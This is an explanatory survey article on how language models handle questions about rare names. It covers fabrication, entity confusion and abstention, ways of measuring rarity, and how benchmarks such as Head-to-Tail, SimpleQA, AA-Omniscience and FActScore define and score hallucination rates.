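# How language models answer questions about rare names: invented facts, mistaken identity, and the effects of model size and prompting

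## What can happen when a model is asked about a rare name

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them who somebody was, where a village is or when a museum opened. The model has a good chance of answering correctly when the name is famous. When the name is rare, it may still answer correctly, but it may also decline to answer, describe somebody else, make up a life story or produce text that doesn't answer the question.

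### Answering from memory

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts (billions of them, in most current models). During training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and its weights are adjusted slightly to make the actual token more likely. Nobody enters facts by hand, but if thousands of documents mention Dante together with Florence, the adjustments add up, and the finished model will answer a question about Dante's birthplace with "Florence". *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) calls what a model stores this way parametric knowledge. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights alone, without search or supplied documents. Many products now attach a search engine, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*,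 treat these tool-using systems as a separate case because they can find facts that their weights do not hold.

A language model always has a most likely next token, so it doesn't return an empty result for an unknown name as a database would. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that training by prediction rewards guessing, since the model must always produce some next word. A model answers "I don't know" only if training has made those words more likely than a guess.

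A base model has been trained only to predict text. It usually takes a second stage of training for a model to learn to answer requests. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how such text would continue on a random web page. Similarly, a base model might follow a question about an obscure person with another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

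An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good responses and ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted GPT-3 to score well with that second model. This stage needed less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into training the base model, and OpenAI sees it as bringing out abilities GPT-3 already had. It therefore probably adds little knowledge of minor Danish engineers, but it can change what the model does when it has no facts to recall. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that recognizing a name switches this default off. A familiar-looking name can also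 switch it off when the model has no facts about that name, and the model then makes up an answer.

### Why most names are rare

A long-tail entity is a person, place, work, organisation or other named thing that appears rarely in a model's training text. The cutoff for "rarely" is a matter of choice, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the literature. They also point out that rarity can come from language, culture, specialised subject matter or time. A politician well known in Addis Ababa could easily be a long-tail entity for a model trained mostly on English.

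Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted entities by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The most popular entities are the head, the next group is the torso, and the rest are the tail. For films and other titles on the database IMDb, with popularity measured by votes, the head holds 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7,536,482, or 99.94% of all titles. Of the people on IMDb, 98.31% are in the tail. The tail makes up a smaller share where Sun and colleagues had to use the number of recorded facts instead of votes or views, such as 82.93% for DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

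When attention is this unequal, dividing titles into groups that each receive a third of it will always produce a huge tail, including some titles with a respectable following. Raw counts are stronger evidence that most names in almost any catalogue are rare. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected 1.92 million academic papers and found a median of 7 citations; 36.9% of the papers had two or fewer. It is unclear whether users ask about rare names as often as well-known ones, and Sun and colleagues note that the query logs that could settle this are not public.

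### Measuring rarity

Ideally, researchers would count how often a name occurs in the training text. Most companies do not release that text, so researchers use a measure of the name's popularity instead.

Wikipedia page views are the easiest way to estimate how often a name appears in training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, across 22 models, they correlate at 0.70 on average with the probability a model assigns to the name itself (1 would mean the same ranking, 0 no relation). In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with actual counts, because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training text. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens and found an average correlation with page views of about 0.76. This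 somewhat overstates how well page views work, since the sample contained only the most and the least mentioned entities of each type. Among the least mentioned alone, the correlation fell to 0.10, and for people to practically zero. Some drop is expected within a narrower range, and the correlation also fell among the most mentioned, to 0.41. Even so, the OLMo models' own judgments of which of two rare entities was more popular tracked the counts better, at about 0.3. Page views are therefore good enough to distinguish a Nobel laureate from an obscure chemist but nearly useless for ranking two obscure chemists.

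Counting documents reflects the training text more closely but takes far more computation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software that recognises entities over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. When they read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no help. Counting the documents that mention the person is easier, but that count no longer correlated with accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both the person and the answer, which is the range where rare names fall. Plain text searches can also overcount. Zhong and colleagues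 got 49.3 million Google hits for a paper with no citations because its short title, "Is this tragic or comic", matched unrelated pages.

Citation counts for papers and researchers are stable and easy to get. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 140 models on 345 computer scientists and found that citations and the h-index (another citation-based score) explain only about 35% of the variation in who gets recognised. Widely used software can make its author much better known than papers do. Common names reduce recognition. With citations held equal, models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those with uniquely spelled names. Citation counts can also be wrong. In a closer audit of 20 researchers, four systems researchers had many citations but little recognition, and three of them had been credited with the work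 of namesakes in other fields.

The number of entries in a knowledge base appears to be a worse measure than any of these. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that it had a correlation of only 0.29 with counts in training text. Measures of how rare a name is also don't capture how rare a particular fact about it is. Among entities with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, Li found that models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%.

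### Six outcomes for one question

Suppose Edvin Munck was a Danish engineer from Aarhus who designed railway bridges, and a few web pages mention him. A user asks, "Who was Edvin Munck?" Munck is invented, and the answers in the table are illustrative.

| Outcome | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | Edvin Munck was a Danish engineer from Aarhus who designed railway bridges. |
| Abstention | I don't have reliable information about anyone of that name. |
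| Entity confusion | He was the Norwegian painter of *The Scream*. |
| Fabrication | Edvin Munck (1902–1968) was a Swedish composer whose opera *The Salt Road* opened in Malmö in 1937. |
| Repetition | Who was Edvin Munck? Who was Edvin Munck? Who was Edvin Munck? |
| Nonsense | Edvin Munck was the Munck of the Edvin, and the Edvin of the Munck was the |

Abstention covers any response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. Entity confusion is a wrong answer whose details belong to someone else, such as Edvard Munch, the similarly named painter of *The Scream*. Fabrication is a wrong answer whose details belong to nobody, such as the nonexistent composer of *The Salt Road*. A reader can usually tell which has happened by checking a full description, but a one-word answer gives less to check. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The correct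 answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a different novel called *Choke*, so this looks like entity confusion. They also asked for the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the visual effects of the film *John Carter*, and GPT-4 answered "Actor". It may have confused him with another Singh, or it may have given the most likely job for a name in a film's credits.

A correct answer can also be luck. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that models can guess some facts, such as nationality, from the form of a name. Someone who had never heard of Munck could reasonably guess from his name that he was Scandinavian.

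Degenerate text includes both repetition and nonsense, where the output loops, rephrases itself or follows an empty pattern instead of answering. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) use the term only for looser patterns and count verbatim repetition separately. They found that stronger models tend to fabricate where weaker ones repeat themselves. Some experiments rule out a correct answer as a possible outcome by asking about invented names, as Jung and Gonen (2026) did in *PhantomBench* with more than 60,000 non-existent terms.

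Many real answers do not fit a single row of the table. For example, in "Edvin Munck was a Danish engineer, born in Copenhagen in 1880," the profession is true and the birthplace false. Sun and colleagues would count this as wrong, as they do any partly wrong answer. Li's grading of answers about researchers gives half credit for the right field without a supporting detail. Zhong and colleagues asked who wrote particular papers, and scored the names instead of giving each answer a single verdict. If a paper has four authors and the model lists four names, two of them right, then two names are invented and two authors are missing. Half of the listed names are false, but the main error score is 67%, because it divides the four invented or missing names by the six different names involved.

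### Three rates

Most studies sort answers into right, wrong and declined, and report a rate. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, answer 30 wrongly and decline 20.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer rate | 30 wrong ÷ 100 questions | 30% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 30 wrong ÷ 80 attempted | 37.5% |
| Guess rate | 30 wrong ÷ 50 not answered correctly | 60% |

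The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The error rate among attempted answers is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, so it indicates how far to distrust an answer. The guess rate is the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It barely reflects how much the model knows. A model that gets 99 questions right and the last one wrong has a guess rate of 100%.

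A model that declines to answer more often can have a much lower error rate without knowing more. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined more often.

Authors use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Sun and colleagues use it for the wrong-answer rate, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which reports the error rate among attempted answers separately. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses it for the guess rate. So do Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, but they add partly correct answers to the denominator.

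Their results show why published hallucination rates cannot be compared until the denominator of each is known. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% of answers correct and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate is a share of only the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, which makes about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% correct and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per hundred. By hallucination rate, Haiku looks three times as reliable. But if partly correct answers are left out, wrong answers make up about 56% of GPT-5's answers and about 58% of Haiku's, so a user has about as much reason to doubt an answer from one as from the other.

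The numerator can differ too. Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. Under that definition, "Possibly an engineer from Copenhagen" would not count, even though it is wrong because Munck came from Aarhus.

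## Short factual questions about real but obscure entities

When a short question has one accepted answer, such as a birthplace or a year, a program can sort thousands of responses into right, wrong and declined. Researchers can therefore test far more entities than they could by grading full biographies, and can see how the share of each kind of response changes as names get rarer.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

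Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents it was trained on. They used models whose training text is public and questions from existing trivia collections such as TriviaQA, and counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had ten thousand.

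That correlation doesn't prove that having more relevant documents makes a model more accurate. Questions about much-discussed subjects might be easier for other reasons, such as a model being able to infer the answer from related facts. To test this, the team trained one model, with 4.8 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web pages. They trained a second on the same collection after removing every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had few to begin with, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly.

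Larger models did better on questions with few relevant documents, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on such questions. A model three orders of magnitude larger than BLOOM would have 176 trillion parameters. Other researchers have since fitted laws that relate recall to both size and frequency. The estimate by Kandpal and colleagues assumes that only size changes, but developers have also changed the training data and the length of training. It may well be right for a larger BLOOM, but it looks too pessimistic as a forecast of how well models would answer such questions by 2026. That comparison is loose because the newer question sets don't include document counts.

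### Questions sorted by popularity

Alex Mallen and colleagues built the question set PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated about 14,000 questions from the database Wikidata, using templates for 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models did worse on less popular subjects, and larger models improved mostly on popular ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got roughly 16% right, and a far larger version of GPT-3 got only 19%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

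PopQA's scoring does not separate wrong answers from refusals, so it gives no guess rate. Head-to-Tail, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, counts the two separately. Its 18,171 questions were generated from 423 templates and cover films, books, academic work and the general contents of DBpedia, with equal numbers for head, torso and tail entities. The prompt asked for a brief answer, or "unsure" if the model had little confidence, and gave one example of each. ChatGPT graded the responses, and the team agreed with 98% of the 840 grades they checked by hand.

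The table shows two of the 16 models they tested. The two right-hand columns follow from their figures for correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Entities | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 20% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 36% | 65% |
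| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 38% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 41% | 86% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both answered fewer questions correctly when the entities were rarer. Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers about them, but GPT-4 gave fewer because it declined to answer much more often, so models don't always make more errors about obscure names. When either model did answer, it was less likely to be right if the name was rare. GPT-4 declined so often partly because of the prompt, since Sun and colleagues found that inviting the answer "unsure" significantly reduced wrong answers.

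Other models leaned more strongly towards either answering or declining. LLaMA (33B), an older base model, answered 18.2% of all questions correctly and 80.0% incorrectly, so it almost never declined. ChatGPT answered only slightly more correctly (20.3%), but it got just 14.1% wrong because it declined most questions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training account for the difference.

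The drop in accuracy from head to tail varied widely by subject. GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 59.3% in the head to 10.9% in the tail, while on books it was 22.8% in the head, 24.3% in the torso and 16.9% in the tail. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 answered only 46% correctly. The rarity of the attribute mattered less than the rarity of the entity. GPT-4 scored 42.9% on common attributes and 36.8% on rare ones, while ChatGPT did slightly better on the rare ones.

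### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

GPT-4 had the best overall score on Head-to-Tail in 2023, at 31%. Seeing what has changed with later models requires newer question sets, which contain questions chosen for their difficulty and do not sort entities by popularity.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has 4,326 human-written questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Yona and colleagues give an example of the questions in such tests: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debut? The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. At the release, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined about 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and declined 35%. The guess rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer,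 was therefore about 98% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers, repetitive questions and a lopsided choice of topics in SimpleQA. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left 1,000 questions, and they rewrote the instructions for the automatic grader. Politics is the largest topic at 18%, according to a description of the new set, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Dates make up 22% of the answers, people 20% and numbers 19%.

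SimpleQA and its revision combine two measures into an F1 score: accuracy over all questions, and accuracy over the questions that the model attempted. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions).

Under this formula, one more attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. An attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original comparison, had an F1 of 55.6, so any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right would raise its expected score. A developer who tunes a model for this score has little reason to make it say "I don't know".

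Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely declined to answer. Google DeepMind (2025) reports an accuracy of 54.5%, which together with the F1 score implies that the model attempted about 96% of the questions. It therefore answered about 42% of all questions wrongly, which gives a guess rate of about 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 72.1% accuracy by December 2025.

Within about two years, models went from failing most of these questions to answering most of them from memory. Yona and colleagues argue that most such progress has come from storing more facts rather than from better recognising which facts are missing. In their results for SimpleQA Verified, most leading models decline very few questions, and the models with lower error rates mostly give fewer correct answers too. They doubt that models can tell their true answers from their false ones well enough to avoid this trade-off. In their simulation,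 a model starts with 25% of its answers wrong and has a confidence signal about as good as those in published studies. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience penalises guessing more heavily. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues, who built it, used a program to generate questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, and people then reviewed the questions. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. Many concern technical details, so the benchmark tests specialised knowledge in general, not just knowledge of rare names.

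The headline measure is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so a guess is expected to raise it only if it is more likely right than wrong, a much stricter threshold than 28%. At first, only four of the 40 models that Artificial Analysis tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that it had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

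Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, fixing faulty ones and adding new ones. The models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model has become worse.

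The table shows accuracy and guess rate for four current models, using scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The guess rate is what Artificial Analysis calls its hallucination rate, and its denominator also includes partly correct answers.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 22 |
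| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most about 53% | at most 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 50% | 4% | 2 to 4 |

The approximate entries are calculated from the net scores. For example, Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and answered 68% of questions correctly, so it answered 22% wrong, which is about 69% of the questions it did not get right. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which together with its guess rate of 11% implies an accuracy of about 59%. Argon's accuracy must be below 50%, because otherwise its very low guess rate would have put it among the top three on net score.

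Fable 5.1 knows the most of the four models, but its answers are the riskiest to trust. Excluding partly correct answers, about one in four of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with roughly one in fourteen for Carbon. Fable is more useful to someone who will check every answer, but Carbon is clearly better for someone who wants to know who Edvin Munck was and won't look any further.

OpenAI's models have moved in the same direction. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

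This counts against the view that a model can make fewer errors only by giving fewer correct answers. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol had answered half of the questions correctly. If it had then declined questions at random until its guess rate was 51%, its accuracy would have fallen to about 36%, whereas Astra's accuracy rose. Either Astra is fairly good at picking out the questions it would get wrong, or it knows so much more than Sol that the extra knowledge makes up for the correct answers it loses by declining, or (most likely) both contribute. Yona and colleagues' trade-off could still exist in a milder form, since Astra might have got more right if it had guessed at everything. But some leading models now decline often, so the observation that they hardly ever do is out of date. Carbon declines often and still answers more than half of a hard question set correctly.

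### Questions about people in OpenAI's system cards

Developers also run their own tests and publish some of the results in system cards, the technical documents released with new models. For a while, OpenAI's cards included PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini attracted attention because both models did worse than the older o1 on one PersonQA measure.

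| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Implied guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | about 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | about 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | about 75% |

The guess rates assume that accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, which is consistent with each pair adding up to less than 100%. If so, o3 answered more questions about people correctly than o1 did, but also far more incorrectly, because it hardly ever declined to answer. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. The smaller o4-mini had almost as high a guess rate and much lower accuracy. PersonQA is less informative about obscurity because OpenAI did not publish the questions, which could be about anyone from heads of state to minor officials.

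OpenAI's later reporting has moved away from single questions about people. Its GPT-5 card, from August 2025, concentrated on false claims in longer answers, including answers to prompts like those ChatGPT users write. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it included results on an internal hallucination benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, tracked these results through archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI first reported 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% when it republished the post, and later restored the original values. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance.

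Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that Astra's system card gives almost no details of this benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without those details, the figure is hard to use. Astra's reported "hallucination rate" is 4.2% on OpenAI's benchmark and 51% on AA-Omniscience. The questions presumably differ in difficulty, and the denominators may differ too, but an outsider cannot work out how much each contributes to the gap. OpenAI has no clear public successor to PersonQA for testing questions about obscure people.

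### What one question per entity leaves out

A single question can understate what a model has learned about an entity. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 where Josef Kittler, a researcher in pattern recognition, received his doctorate. GPT-4 answered the University of Surrey, but the right answer is Cambridge. Kittler was a professor at Surrey for many years, so GPT-4 had evidently learned of his connection to the university. Its answer is scored the same as a wrong answer from a model with no information about him. A single question can also overstate what a model has learned, since a model that names the right university may have no other correct information about the person. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it and failed to recall it.

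A fair question needs to identify one entity, so Sun and colleagues added a detail where a name might be ambiguous, such as a book's year of publication or the title of Kittler's thesis. These details are also clues, so someone who has only seen the name on a gravestone or in an old letter, and can't supply a thesis title, might get a worse answer than the benchmark suggests. The details don't always work, as GPT-4's answer about the 1996 novel *Choke* showed.

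"Obscure" also means different things in different benchmarks. Head-to-Tail ranks popularity within each catalogue, so a much-cited scholar counts as popular although few people outside the field have heard of them. GPT-4 scored 15.8% on popular academic entities, lower than its 16.9% on the *least* popular books. Other questions ask for rare facts about famous entities. One Head-to-Tail question asks for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The answer is Churchill College, Cambridge, but GPT-4 chose Balliol, Trinity's neighbour. In SimpleQA Verified, 41% of the answers are dates or numbers, which can be hard to remember about anyone, so a low score on it is weak evidence about how the same model would respond to "Who was Edvin Munck?"

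The selection of questions matters most in interpreting the scores. As Epoch AI notes, the original SimpleQA questions were chosen for being difficult for GPT-4. GPT-4 could not have answered some of them at all, but it was probably just unlucky on others and would have done better on a second try. A later model with exactly the same knowledge should therefore score somewhat higher. This effect explains far from all of the rise to 72%, but it means the rise overstates the growth in knowledge. The selection may also favour models whose gaps in knowledge differ from GPT-4's.

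Artificial Analysis did something similar when it discarded the saturated questions. Comparisons between models on the same version remain useful, although a difference of a point or two means little. With 3,000 questions and one run per model, chance alone gives each accuracy a margin of nearly two points either way. Absolute scores also depend on the cut-off for removing easy questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% on the remaining questions, but could have scored 50% or 80% with a different cut-off.

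## Biographies, author lists and complaints from real people

Someone who asks "Who was Edvin Munck?" usually wants a paragraph, and grading a whole paragraph as right or wrong gives very little information about its accuracy. Researchers therefore usually split long answers into separate claims and check each one.

### Grading claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed a method that later studies have copied and adapted. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement containing one piece of information. "Edvin Munck was a Danish engineer, born in Copenhagen in 1880" contains four of them: his nationality, profession, birthplace and year of birth. A grader compares each claim with a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and decides whether the source supports it. The score for one biography is

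precision = supported claims ÷ all claims,

and a model's FActScore is its average precision over all the biographies it writes. People it declines to describe are left out of the average.

The method gives every claim equal weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists as one of its basic assumptions. A wrong year of birth therefore lowers the score as much as an invented murder conviction. Omissions don't lower it at all. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

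An unsupported claim may still be true. If the source has no birth year for Munck, "born in 1880" fails the check even if it is right. This matters more for rare names because less has been written about them.

### Precision and rarity

Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people with the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]." Freelancers split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims and 58.3% of those from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. Short Wikipedia articles may explain some of this drop, but are unlikely to explain all 64 points. The figure also fell by half for Perplexity AI, which searches the web. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so the results don't cover people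 as obscure as Munck.

Errors also became more common towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models tend to begin with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. If a model has credited Munck with an opera called *The Salt Road*, anything it adds about the plot will be wrong too. A short question about his nationality would not reveal these errors.

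In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted names from a million real conversations between users and chatbots, and kept the 7,917 for which a Google search found usable pages. About 52% had no Wikipedia page among those results. This is some of the best evidence that users ask about obscure things, although the study counts each name once, however many people asked about it.

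The team asked 15 models for a paragraph on each name and checked the claims against the web pages. They estimated each name's rarity from the probability that the model Llama 3 8B assigned to it. Models without web search did significantly worse on rarer names, and all eight models in a further comparison did worse on names without a Wikipedia page. Both comparisons count a description as a success only if every claim is supported, and count an abstention as a failure. Some of the drop could therefore come from models declining to answer more often, rather than inventing more facts.

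People were a particularly difficult subject. GPT-4o's precision was 88% for people and 94% for places, while the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 59% and 85%. These figures are probably somewhat too low. Zhao and colleagues rechecked the claims marked unsupported for 50 entities, and roughly a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes. Either the retrieved passages lacked the relevant information or the grading model misjudged the claim. Missing information is likely to be a bigger problem for rare names, which have fewer pages to retrieve. Zhao and colleagues also removed names with several meanings, which made checking easier but excluded many of the names that a model might confuse.

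### What a precision score leaves out

Two models can have the same precision and produce very different numbers of false claims. Min and colleagues asked two small models built on the same base model, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, to write biographies of 500 people. Automatic grading gave both a precision of about 40%, but Vicuna wrote much longer biographies. The last three columns below are approximate because they are calculated from that shared precision.

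| Model | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported claims per 100 people asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 17.4 | 7 | 10 | 1,040 |
| Vicuna 7B | 45.6 | 18 | 27 | 2,490 |

Vicuna gives more than twice as much supported information as Alpaca, but also more than twice as many claims that need correcting. The last column accounts for the 9% of people Vicuna declined to describe; Alpaca never declined. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside precision.

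Abstention can change which model looks best. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, ahead of GPT-4o at 92.3%. But Haiku answered only 73% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 95%. On the 5,891 entities that all the top five models described, GPT-4o led by 95.1% to 93.7%. Haiku had ranked first largely because it declined to describe difficult entities.

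Even with 95% precision, only 39.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions of those 5,891 entities were fully supported. If errors were spread evenly over its roughly 27 claims per description, about 26% would have been fully supported. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain descriptions, so a reader can't assume that every one is 95% right. Trivial claims, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university, can also inflate precision.

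### The right entity with the wrong details

A model's description may get a few details wrong, or it may be about something else altogether. *KGHaluBench* separates these failures by first checking whether a response fits the entity. Its questions ask for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A program picks the entities at random from Wikidata and compares each response with the entity's Wikipedia description, using similarity of meaning and shared words. Other models then check the three facts, but only in responses that are similar enough to the description.

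The first check is fairly rough. It agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, and a description of another Danish bridge engineer might well pass as a description of Munck. If a description fails, the check doesn't show whether the model confused Munck with someone else or invented a life for him.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both passed this check on 38.8% of questions, but Llama declined to answer 31.2% of them and Gemma only 2.53%. When they didn't have a suitable description, Llama therefore guessed about half the time and Gemma 96% of the time. Even in the descriptions that passed, about half of the requested facts were wrong or missing for both models, so each model correctly supplied only about 18% of all the facts requested.

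Newer and larger models usually describe the right thing. GPT-5 failed the first check on only 8.2% of the questions it attempted, but 23.9% of the facts in its remaining answers were wrong or missing. A reader who recognises the right person in an answer might easily trust the dates as well, even though they may be wrong.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, graded English and Chinese descriptions claim by claim to find which kinds of detail tend to occur in false claims. Numbers and dates had especially high error rates. The Chinese descriptions covered 90 Wikipedia entities, split equally among three bands of monthly page views divided at 1,000 and 100,000. But the paper reported errors by type of detail and not by band, so the results don't show how much harder the rarely viewed entities were. They also don't show whether models do worse in English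 or Chinese, because the English descriptions came from a separate collection of biographies.

### Authors and co-authors

Author lists are easier to check than biographies, because a bibliographic database has the right names. Tests that use them also cover far more obscure work than most biography tests. Zhong and colleagues selected 9,108 papers from eight fields and 13 citation ranges, then gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. They scored each list by the share of wrong or missing names among all the names involved.

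For papers with at most two citations, the error score was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. More than a third of the papers in the full collection are cited that rarely, so an author of an ordinary, little-read paper should expect near-total failure. The relationship between citations and errors held when Zhong and colleagues controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors. Each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by about 35%.

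A separate score for wrong names alone showed the same trend, so counting the missing names hardly affects the result. Models also tended to list too many authors when a paper had only a few. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them wrong. Zhong and colleagues' program only checked whether a name was on the paper's author list, so some of the names they call fabricated may belong to real researchers who had nothing to do with the paper.

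The prompt required a list of names and didn't allow a model to decline. The error scores therefore show what happens when a user insists on an answer or a program requires one in a fixed format, but they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot would give false authors when it could decline. Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of the Claude model in this test, declined 49.4% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which allowed it to.

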